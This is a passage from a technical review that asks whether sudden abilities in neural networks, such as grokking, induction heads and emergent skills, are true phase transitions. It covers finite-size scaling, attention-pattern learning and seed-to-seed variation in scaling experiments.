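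The change became steeper as p grew. The Binder curves crossed near a fraction of 0.39 in the first set and 0.42 in the second, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. Bi and colleagues also fitted the height of the susceptibility peak with a power law in p and with a curve that levels off. The power law fit better by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fits, and by 16.8 points in the second set. If each prime contributed one peak to the comparison, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first set and 16 times in the second.

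This is the most careful test of a phase transition in a trained transformer so far, and the paper states which results would have counted against its claim. The evidence against a crossover is still weaker than the scores suggest. The levelling curve, 1 − e^(−bp), can't rise faster than in proportion to p, so a peak that rises faster than that favours the power law even if it levels off at some larger p. The largest prime tested is only 7.5 times the smallest, so the peak could still level off beyond that range.

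The limit on training time could also affect the measured boundary. Each run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. If the training set is 40 per cent of the table, that allows more than 13,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. The delay before generalisation grows rapidly as the training fraction falls, so the boundary may partly reflect which networks had enough time to generalise.

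The type of transition is unresolved. In the second set, the lowest values of U at the two largest primes were negative, and extrapolation to infinite p gave −0.67. U would take that value if one run in five had condensed and the order parameter were zero in the rest, and such a split would point to a first-order transition. But the 50 runs at each setting formed a single broad cluster instead of two.

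The result also concerns larger tasks and larger training fractions, not larger networks. Bi and colleagues chose to vary p because changing a network's width or depth would change the kind of system they were studying. They expect the fixed network to become a bottleneck if p is increased far beyond the range they studied.

### Other physical measurements of grokking

Varying network size is not enough to identify a transition if the analysis combines all the sizes into one measurement. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) trained networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters on exclusive or, a task with only four possible inputs. At intervals during training, Wang used an artificial process to spread the largest components of the gradient across a random graph of the parameters, and counted the updates that followed. The largest of these cascades, or avalanches,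 grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent D was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards, while random gradients gave 0.99.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) proposes D as an order parameter for grokking. Wang describes the change in D as gradual. Calculating one value of D requires all eight network sizes, so nobody can check whether the change becomes narrower with size. The same four inputs served as both training and test data, so the experiment can't show delayed generalisation, though Wang reports that a companion study found the same pattern in modular addition.

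Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used the renormalisation group, a method that merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how their couplings change. Hidden units have no positions, so Chen and colleagues arranged 500 of them in a line according to how strongly they affect one another. They then merged neighbours in pairs and derived critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a transition. The derived exponents agreed to within 10 per cent with those measured directly from 30 training runs.

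Agreement between two estimates at one size doesn't establish a transition, and the main benchmark has only one size. Its order parameter, the total squared weight, is well above zero on both sides of the change. Its variance across runs peaked at epoch 118, while test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. If these two points mark the same transition, they should converge as the system grows, but testing this would require a series of sizes. The method is also questionable because one of the two numbers used to calculate the exponents is negative, while the theory requires both to be powers of a positive scale factor. Chen and colleagues fairly call their thermodynamic terms "effective descriptions".

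### Breaks in the text that models write

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* relies on agreement between several statistics, but these are less independent than they look. The experiment trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five seeds. It split the generated text into 21-word windows and counted how many words in each were correct, meaning that they also occur in the training text. According to the paper, the variance of such a count should equal its mean if the events are random and unrelated. The ratio of variance to mean fell below one for correct words and rose towards one for incorrect words, with a break around epochs 230 to 250.

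A simpler explanation for both trends is that the model just gets more words right. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones, so both ratios move as reported when q rises. The paper's other main statistic, the distance from a Poisson distribution, changes for the same reason. This doesn't explain why the ratio for correct words briefly returns towards one during the change.

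By default, the model also generated text by greedy decoding, always choosing its most probable character. A small shift in the probabilities of two characters can then change the text suddenly, just as a small shift between two answers can change the grade on a multiple-choice question. The loss, which is computed from the probabilities themselves, stayed smooth. The experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show whether the break would sharpen in larger models.

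*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general method that does not require choosing a statistic in advance. The method varies a parameter in small steps and compares the probabilities of whole outputs just below each point with those just above it. The resulting score ranges from zero, if the two sets of outputs are indistinguishable, to one, if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart, and a peak in the score marks a candidate transition.

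In the simplest experiment, models had to say whether a number was larger than 42. Two models fine-tuned for instructions or conversation showed a clear peak at 42, and the base models showed none. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because they represent numbers up to 2020 as one token and later ones as two. Both peaks mark abrupt changes in output that are unrelated to a system becoming large.

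Arnold and colleagues also compared checkpoints saved while a Pythia model was training. With short prompts, they found peaks near checkpoints 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed at a single checkpoint and then almost returned to its earlier form, so the peaks did not separate two lasting phases. Averaging over six checkpoints on either side suppressed such outliers and left a peak near 80,000, around the time the weights in one layer changed quickly.

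The method helps find places to investigate because it needs no scoring rule and can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't distinguish a transition from a crossover. Arnold and colleagues define a phase transition as any sudden shift in qualitative behaviour, which is reasonable for a search but doesn't address the question of size.

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, makes larger claims. It reports that S-shaped curves fitted the data in 47 of 48 comparisons across twelve abilities, that curves from different architectures collapsed onto one, and that its predictions were four times as accurate as those of power laws. The abstract doesn't name the models or tasks or say how the predictions were made, so these figures need checking before they count as evidence. A good fit would also prove little,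 since the exact-match formula gives an S-shaped curve too. Most S-shaped curves will roughly coincide after rescaling if the threshold and width of each can be chosen freely. Finite-size scaling is stricter because the same few exponents have to explain how the curves shift and narrow at every size.

### Sampling temperature

A language model's user can set its temperature, T, when generating text. The model divides the score of each possible next token by T before turning the scores into probabilities. Near T = 0 it almost always picks the most probable token, and at very high T it picks almost uniformly at random. Physicists use the same formula for heat, but any transition found by varying T is a change in the text that a trained model writes. It is not evidence of how the model acquired an ability.

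For one prompt, Arnold and colleagues found peaks at T ≈ 0.02 and T ≈ 0.5 in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They think the upper peak is better described as a crossover, because it also appears in a trivial model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores context. The comparison with heat is also limited, because a magnet in equilibrium follows a distribution over complete arrangements of spins, whereas a language model fixes its tokens one by one. As a result, the text's average "energy", the negative logarithm of its probability at T = 1, can fall as the temperature rises, which is impossible for the magnet.

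Others report a real transition. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) reports that one group found signs of a critical temperature between repetitive and incoherent output in GPT-2 and Pythia. The group analysed the parts of speech in generated texts of 512 words or tokens. One sign was that correlations between distant positions decayed as a power law, as they do in a magnet at its critical temperature.

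Kühn and Rosenow show that power-law correlations are an unreliable sign of a phase transition. They built an artificial language in which each text starts as a single symbol and doubles in length ten times, to 1,024 tokens. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token and vary the temperature without training a network. Correlations followed a power law at all the temperatures they tried. They found neither the constant long-distance correlation of an ordered phase nor a clear change to exponential decay.

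The branching produces the power law because two tokens r places apart are typically separated by only about 2 log₂ r links in the tree. If every link multiplies their correlation by 0.8, the correlation is 0.8^(2 log₂ r), which equals r^(−0.64). Exponential decay along the tree therefore becomes a power law along the text, without requiring a special temperature. Their language is far simpler than English and they tested a limited range of lengths, so this doesn't refute the findings on GPT-2, but it shows that power-law correlations alone don't establish a transition.

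### Random grammars

The dispute over random grammars shows how a convincing simulation can mislead. DeGiuli's random language model generates sentences from a grammar whose rules have random probabilities, and a parameter ε sets how unequal those probabilities are. In simulations, an order parameter was close to zero for large ε and clearly above zero for small ε. DeGiuli interpreted this as the onset of grammatical order, perhaps similar to a child's first grammatical speech.

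Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, found that the order parameter depends only on the rule probabilities and on how often each symbol occurs. For sentences that never end, the symbol frequencies follow from the leading eigenvector of a matrix, and their distribution changes smoothly with ε. This order parameter therefore has no transition for any finite number of symbols, even in infinitely long sentences. They calculated the Binder cumulant directly for infinite sentences, so its smoothness wasn't a result of small samples. For sentences that can end, the evidence against a transition is numerical.

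A transition could still have emerged as the number of symbols grew. From two to ten symbols, the dip in the Binder cumulant deepened, as it would if a transition were forming, but it also moved towards ε = 0, so it probably doesn't settle at any positive value of ε. Checking only whether the dip deepened would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Nakaishi and Hukushima suggested that a transition might need a grammar in which neighbouring symbols affect one another. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues simulated such a grammar in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026). Each symbol can split into two copies or change into another symbol, and at low temperature it tends to change to match its neighbours. In sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols, the susceptibility peak near a temperature of 0.24 grew with sentence length. Correlations decayed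 slowly at all temperatures below that and quickly above it. Toji and colleagues identify this as a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which a range of temperatures behaves like a critical point.

The result is surprising because one-dimensional systems in equilibrium generally have no transition if only nearby parts interact. Toji and colleagues suggest that symbols now far apart were neighbours when the sentence was short, and that some of this early influence remains. A similar mechanism produces power laws without a transition in Kühn and Rosenow's grammar, so the slow decay at low temperature is weak evidence by itself. The growth of the susceptibility with length is stronger evidence, but it is numerical, and a steep power law is hard to distinguish from exponential decay over a limited range. No network learns anything in either grammar, so even a proof that the transition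 does or does not exist would be a result about a way of generating sentences, not about emergent abilities.

### Literal and figurative uses

The term "phase transition" applies literally where the limit of infinite size has been worked out, as it has for the jump in the noisy perceptron and for percolation on a random graph. The escape from a plateau with k = 3 also becomes a step in that limit, but the step occurs in time, not between equilibrium states. Grokking in modular addition is a serious candidate, though the order of the transition and whether it survives at larger sizes are still undecided.

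Other papers borrow mostly vocabulary from physics. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, say openly that their regions of similar accuracy are "analogous to phases". *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) is easier to misread. It plots internal states of trained and untrained networks and draws a "coexistence band" where between 16 and 84 per cent of the weighted neighbouring points come from trained networks. A point's position in this band is a poor guide to whether the network was trained, whereas coexistence in physics means that two states are both stable under the same conditions.

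The jumps reported in 2022 are also phase transitions only by analogy, because those plots have no measure of system size separate from the control parameter. Varying the amount of relevant training data at each of several model sizes would test the comparison properly. The experiments that mixed invented biographies into web text already varied both the proportion of biographies and the model size. If memorisation is a real transition, the range of proportions over which it sets in should narrow, relative to the threshold, as the models grow.

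## Transformer experiments in which attention patterns are learned abruptly

In some transformers, researchers can identify what changes inside the network when an ability suddenly appears. The change is often in attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Each layer has one or more attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. Each token's score is the dot product of the query and that token's key. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives weights that add up to one. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, using these weights.

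The table of weights is the head's attention pattern. It is roughly uniform at the start of training, so in a context of 512 tokens each token gets about 0.2 per cent of the weight. To get half the weight, a token must score about 6.2 higher than each of the others. Copying a name from earlier in a text requires a sparse pattern of this kind, which can take a long time to learn.

### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

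Suppose a text contains an unfamiliar name, "Ada Quill", and later the word "Ada" again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict that "Quill" comes next. The first, a previous-token head, gives nearly all its weight to the token just before the current one. At "Quill", it copies information about "Ada" into the network's representation of "Quill". The second, an induction head, is in a later layer. At the second "Ada", its query matches tokens that came after an "Ada", so it gives most weight to "Quill" and raises the probability of that token. An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because a head's score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and "Quill" itself contains no information about the token before it.

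*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. At a difference of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct 500th token 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was visible as a small bump in the average loss.

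Two interventions suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a token's key could include the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not remove heads from their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Most of the 34 models also saw the same text in the same order, so their shared timing is weaker evidence than it would be from 34 independent training runs.

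*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* includes a replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The replicators replaced the attention patterns of two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing a head this prevented. Attending only to the previous token prevented 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule prevented about 65 per cent, and also matching on the two preceding tokens prevented another 10 percentage points. The standard description of an induction head is therefore incomplete even for very small models.

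### Why attention stays uniform and then focuses

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain the delay with a task that they could analyse. Each input consists of T random tokens with d dimensions, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last token alone. A simplified network averages the tokens using adjustable attention weights and multiplies the result by an adjustable matrix. Let w be the overlap between this matrix and the correct one, and let a be the amount by which the last token's attention score exceeds the others. Early in training, with time in units of T√d,

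dw/dt = 1 + a, da/dt = w.

Both quantities start at zero. The matrix improves from the first step, but slowly, because the last token contributes only 1/T of the average. Attention gets no signal until the matrix is partly right, since focusing on the last token doesn't help a network that can't yet use it. At time 0.1, w has reached 0.1 but a is only 0.005. After that, each speeds up the other, as with the two weights in a row whose product has to match a target. The plateau lasts for a time proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the input length doubles the plateau's duration.

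Repetition in the data shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in each input, it gets B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is B times shorter. Repetition across inputs also shortens the plateau. If one particular token fills the relevant position in a share p of the examples, the plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5. The network quickly learns the right output for the repeated token, attention then focuses on that position, and the remaining outputs become easier to learn. In the long run, however, the network learns more slowly than it would with varied data.

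The theory correctly predicts the direction of these effects in real transformers, but not their size. When Zucchet and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a more realistic version of the task, the plateau grew as T^0.80 and d^1.29 instead of the predicted T and √d, and the exponents changed with the optimiser.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested a recall task that transformers typically solve with an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the network has to output the second. The time to reach 5 per cent accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs makes it nearly five times as long. They suspect that the exponent is high because two attention patterns have to form together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar dependence, on the square of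 the context length. In the recall task, repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led the network to pick the most frequent answer in the sequence, which fails on data without repetition.

### Easier strategies that come first

A slow improvement can also prepare a network for an abrupt jump in accuracy. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a network with two attention layers and a classifier. The network saw eight labelled items and had to predict the label of a ninth, out of 32 possible labels. It first learned to choose at random among the eight labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100 per cent, even for kinds of item that had not occurred in training. The attention patterns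 of a previous-token head and an induction head appeared only at the jump.

Reddy reduced the network to three numbers, all zero at the start: β for attention to the previous token, γ for the induction head's matching, and c for how well the classifier reads a label. With N items and L possible labels, the loss is

log[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)],

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 2N), y = γ·e^β/(e^β + N).

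At the start, only c has a nonzero gradient, of size (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or 0.044 in this task. The gradient on γ is proportional to c, and the gradient on β is proportional to both c and γ. The classifier therefore has to improve before the two heads can form, and the loss drops steeply once c, γ and β are all growing.

If N = L, the first gradient also vanishes, because choosing among the labels in the sequence is no better than guessing. Reddy tested this case with eight labels in total. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly settled into a worse one. When the sequence omits some labels, the model can first learn to choose among those present, and this easier step helps it learn the harder one, as with a staircase function.

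Learning an easier strategy first doesn't always help a model learn a better one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trains transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The models first predict tokens from their overall frequency in the sequence, then switch rapidly to the correct statistics of pairs, and the study finds evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. In Reddy's task, the easy strategy trains the classifier that the induction head needs, which may be why it helps there. An ability can also arrive in several jumps. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a task that a network learns in three stages, each with its own attention patterns. Accuracy reaches about 75 per cent in the second stage and 100 per cent in the third.

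### Thresholds in the amount and variety of data

These models describe a single training run. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) takes the token dimension d and the number of examples n to infinity at a fixed ratio α = n/d to find a transition in the strict sense. A student with one attention layer has to imitate a teacher that mixes the tokens of a short sentence partly by position and partly by content. One order parameter is the overlap of the student's weights with the teacher's content-matching weights, and another is their overlap with the vector that encodes position.

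Below a critical α, the student with the lowest training loss relies on position and has zero overlap with the teacher. Above it, the lowest loss belongs to a student that matches content and has zero overlap with the position vector. Both solutions are separate minima near the threshold, so the order parameters jump there, as in a first-order transition. The more the teacher relies on position, the more examples it takes to reach the threshold.

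As with the perceptron, training may not reach the best solution. Cui and colleagues confirmed their predictions with d = 1,000 by starting gradient descent close to each minimum, using the teacher's weights as the starting point for the content-matching minimum. From random weights, training could end in either minimum or get stuck in another. The main example uses sentences of only two random tokens, and the calculation assumes, without proof, that a message-passing algorithm converges.

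The number of different tasks in the training data can matter, as well as the number of examples. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* reports that as the variety of tasks increases, transformers switch sharply from memorising their training tasks to learning new ones from context. The paper explains this switch by learning speed rather than by the network running out of room to memorise. It treats the parts that memorise and the parts that generalise as largely independent, so the outcome depends on which learns faster. Reddy's results fit this explanation, since more classes of item slowed memorisation and favoured in-context learning.

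### Supplying the missing pattern

If the plateau occurs because the network has to find the attention pattern, giving it the pattern should remove the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025) biased attention towards the correct pattern on algorithmic tasks, and training converged much faster. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same intervention to a task related to sparse parity. Each sequence has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, and each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits.

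A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in jumps. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches, and each drop came when the network learned one output bit. Baherwani and colleagues examined one drop closely and found that two heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to the correct input bits. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of the correct bits in every head, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. With eight input bits per output instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the added constant converged in under 1,000.

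This is strong evidence about cause, but it comes from a task whose main difficulty is finding the right bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16, which may be why the intermediate cases were the hardest. Once attention covers the right bits evenly, its output encodes how many of them are ones, and the rest of the network only has to determine whether that number is odd or even. The plateau also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with a learned mixing of fixed positions, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer, but did worse on another task where the same local rule applied at every position.

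### From artificial tasks to Pythia

To see whether attention also holds back language models, Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from ten seeds. The models had to copy a string of digits, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people receives something. Each of these four tasks was a single prompt with one correct next token. They defined the point of emergence as the first saved checkpoint at which the model gave that token the highest probability, and found it by binary search. This works only if a model never loses the ability once it has it, which they checked.

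Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned to copy the digits. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. But most checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about two billion tokens) apart. The change that Olsson and colleagues observed took about 2.5 billion tokens, so a change that gradual could look like a single jump here.

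Baherwani and colleagues then tested the cause by patching, or copying part of one model's computation into another. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint with the ability and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran it through the previous checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one and leaving the values and all other weights unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, excluding those that had only shifted attention to the first token of the prompt. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 top heads together recovered most of the improvement. For copying digits, the top heads included a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied.

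The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed to answer the prompt, apart from the right attention patterns. This does not prove that the change began in the attention weights. A head's pattern depends on the output of the layers below it, so a change elsewhere in the network could have produced the new pattern, and patching would copy the effect of that change too. The researchers also chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery.

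The jumps look sharper on single prompts than they would on a benchmark, because different prompts for the same task started working at different times. Prompts for the same task also shared only part of their mechanism. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts had about six of their top 16 heads in common, where chance would give one or two. The experiments also tested elementary abilities in small models. Finding a flaw in a large program, for example, probably requires many attention patterns that form at different times, so this ability need not appear as suddenly as copying a string of digits.

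## What repeated training runs with different random seeds show

The Pythia experiments compared ten seeds at each model size, whereas most scaling plots show a single run per size because large runs cost too much to repeat. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives this reason for reporting single runs throughout. The researchers estimated random variation by repeating the last tenth of one run with three different sets of data, and the average score on ten benchmarks varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. But the three copies shared the first nine tenths of their training. If that stage determines whether a model learns an ability, either all three would have it or none would.

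In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed. They argue that a sudden jump in a scaling curve can come from a gradual change in the probability that a run learns the ability. The work later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

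### Hundreds of runs at each size

In the counting task, the network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out every number from the first to the second. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The network wrote the last digit of the sum first so it could carry as it went, and a marker in front of each digit showed which digits belonged together.

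Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per network size for counting and 200 for addition. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer, and scored answers by exact match. Even networks with one layer counted almost perfectly up to the training length. On longer test sequences, however, networks of the same size often split into two groups, one with very high accuracy and one with very low.

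Zhao and colleagues imitated an ordinary scaling plot by taking one seed and plotting the score of its run at every network size. Of the 250 seeds, seed 93 gave the most abrupt jump on the counting task and seed 205 gave the straightest line. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights in a small network and a large one, so each curve is a series of independent draws. A curve jumps when one run comes from the failing group and the next from the successful group, and it stays smooth when every run comes from the same group and that group slowly improves.

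### How a gradual change produces a jump

Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 per cent at the next model size. The average score rises from 39 to 56 per cent. The median score, however, jumps from 5 to 90 per cent, because most runs fail at the smaller size and most succeed at the larger one.

A researcher who trains one network at each size will get one of four results:

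| Smaller network | Larger network | Probability | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 36% | The ability emerges |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% | High at both sizes |
| Fails | Fails | 24% | Low at both sizes |
| Succeeds | Fails | 16% | The ability disappears |

On the addition task, the most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the average increased more gently. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20 per cent. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy grew gradually with size, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers.

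The same distinction can explain why larger models sometimes do worse. On the counting task, adding heads lowered the average accuracy over part of the range before raising it again. The average accuracy of runs above 50 per cent rose throughout, but fewer runs passed that mark in the middle of the range. For example, if the share of successful runs falls from 80 to 50 per cent while their accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and failed runs score zero, the overall average falls from 64 to 45 per cent. The cut-off may exaggerate the improvement among successful runs, since excluding a run that slips below 50 per cent raises the average of the rest.

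### Two clusters under a continuous score

Exact-match scoring could split the runs into two groups by itself, in line with the argument that the metric produces the jumps. Suppose the runs have error rates per number that are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 50 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. If errors are independent, about 30 per cent of runs will score below 10 per cent on 60-number answers and about 34 per cent will score above 90 per cent. A histogram of the scores would have a peak at each end, although the error rates have no gap.

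Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous error score. For each test answer, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all answers. Averaging over every token would hide most failures. If a network gives one correct number in a 60-number answer a probability of 0.01 and the others a probability close to one, its average loss per number is only 0.08, but its worst loss is 4.6.

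The worst-token loss has no cut-off, so it would not split the evenly spread runs in the example above. Most would have a loss close to zero, with a tail towards higher values and no second peak. On the addition task, the real runs still formed two clusters, which is good evidence that the networks had learned different things and that exact match did not create the division. The evidence from counting is weaker because the failed runs were more spread out. Even in the clearest case, two-layer networks, about a quarter of the runs failed, and these formed only a broad hump in the tail of the distribution.

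Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training, and the continuous score doesn't rule this out. Training stopped after 10,000 steps for counting and 30,000 for addition, and the learning rate decayed during each run. All the networks had converged on sequences of the training length, but grokking shows that performance on new examples can improve long after that. Continuing the failed runs at a constant learning rate would test this possibility.

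### Minimum capacity and the apparent threshold

Zhao and colleagues tracked how the whole distribution of scores changes with size by computing the Wasserstein distance between the runs at each size and those at the largest size. This distance measures how far the scores in one set of runs would have to move to match those in another. On the addition task, it dropped sharply when the networks reached three layers, or two heads per layer in the experiments that varied the width. Below these sizes, no run could add the longer numbers. At these sizes, a group of highly successful runs appeared, with no intermediate size at which all the runs had moderate scores.

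Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. The typical run improved only at a larger size, where successes became slightly more common than failures. Between the two sizes, the distribution of results shifted gradually. Someone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a jump at the larger size and concluded that smaller networks can't learn to add longer numbers, although some of them did.

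The counting task also seems to require a minimum depth. One-layer networks never counted to the test length, whatever their width, possibly because the task needs two operations in sequence, as copying with a previous-token head and an induction head does.

In these results, the sudden change still occurs, but at a smaller size. The share of successful runs and the distribution of scores both changed abruptly between two and three layers, so the claim that breakthroughs come from continuous changes in probability does not hold there. But the number of layers must be a whole number, so the experiment can't distinguish a true threshold from a steep rise. Also, if all 200 runs at some size fail, the probability of success is probably below 1.5 per cent but not necessarily zero, so the minimum capacity could just be the size at which success stops being very rare.

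### Relearning multiple choice in Qwen2.5

Fully training a large language model hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU training data, running each mixture 20 times with a different reinitialisation each time.

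When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored close to zero on MMLU, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the models did not give a valid answer letter. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a group that still failed to follow the format and a group that scored 25 per cent or more. At 20 per cent, the models consistently beat guessing.

To check for separate clusters, Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. The result (p < 0.001) is strong evidence against a single peak, but the test does not count the clusters. The loss on the correct answers showed separate low-scoring groups that accuracy had merged into one. The models' pretraining loss had a single peak, so it would not have revealed which models had learned to answer the questions.

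They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 10 per cent mixture, again with 20 reinitialisations, and every run beat guessing. This suggests that a larger model needs fewer examples to learn the format reliably. However, the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the only cause.

### How far reinitialised models stand in for new ones

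All the runs of a given model reinitialised the top of the network and kept the same lower layers, which already contained most of Qwen2.5's knowledge. Training needed only to reconnect that knowledge to an answer format. This shared starting point could make the runs more alike than independently pretrained models would be, but they could also be less alike, because rebuilding the output layer in a short training run may fail in ways that ordinary pretraining would correct. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns a format, but the sizes of the two groups are weak evidence of how often full pretraining would succeed.

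The available pretraining experiments don't settle whether different random seeds can split models into successes and failures. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different random seeds, using the same data in the same order. After 210 billion tokens, the models' average MMLU score was 25.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The scores showed no sign of two groups, but all ten models were still performing near chance, so they had not reached the stage at which Zhao and colleagues would expect a split. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the average was 70 per cent and the standard deviation 0.1 points, so different seeds don't produce such a split on every benchmark.

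The same ten models scored 37 per cent on MMLU when Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the answer letters. The models therefore had some of the required knowledge before they could use the usual format, which supports choosing the format as the skill to relearn. In a single run, a 13-billion-parameter model suddenly improved on the usual format after about 800 billion tokens, measured by both accuracy and a continuous metric. Repeating that run with other seeds and comparing the models near 800 billion tokens would be a much more direct test than reinitialisation.

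In smaller models, the seed does have large effects after full pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and finds large differences in benchmark accuracy, even when only the starting weights vary. Eight runs are too few to show whether the scores form clusters. The Pythia models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provide stronger evidence of clusters, because some seeds failed to learn to copy digits at smaller sizes, while all ten learned at 160 million and 410 million parameters.

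Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, with 80 seeds, to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main auxiliary verb. Only the second rule correctly turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Models that learn the first rule get almost none of these test sentences right, and models that learn the second get almost all of them right. Here too, some seeds gave smooth scaling trends and others gave jumps. The experiment avoids the problem of shared layers, but because the task involves a choice between two simple rules, a split into two groups is less surprising than it would be for a broad ability.

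### Forecasting a probability and a performance

If runs fall into two groups, the average score is a poor forecast of a single run's score. In the earlier example, the average at the larger size is 56 per cent, but every run scores either 5 or 90 per cent. A more useful forecast would give both the probability that a run succeeds, 60 per cent, and its score if it does, 90 per cent. This probability and score can also change in opposite directions as models grow, as they did on the counting task.

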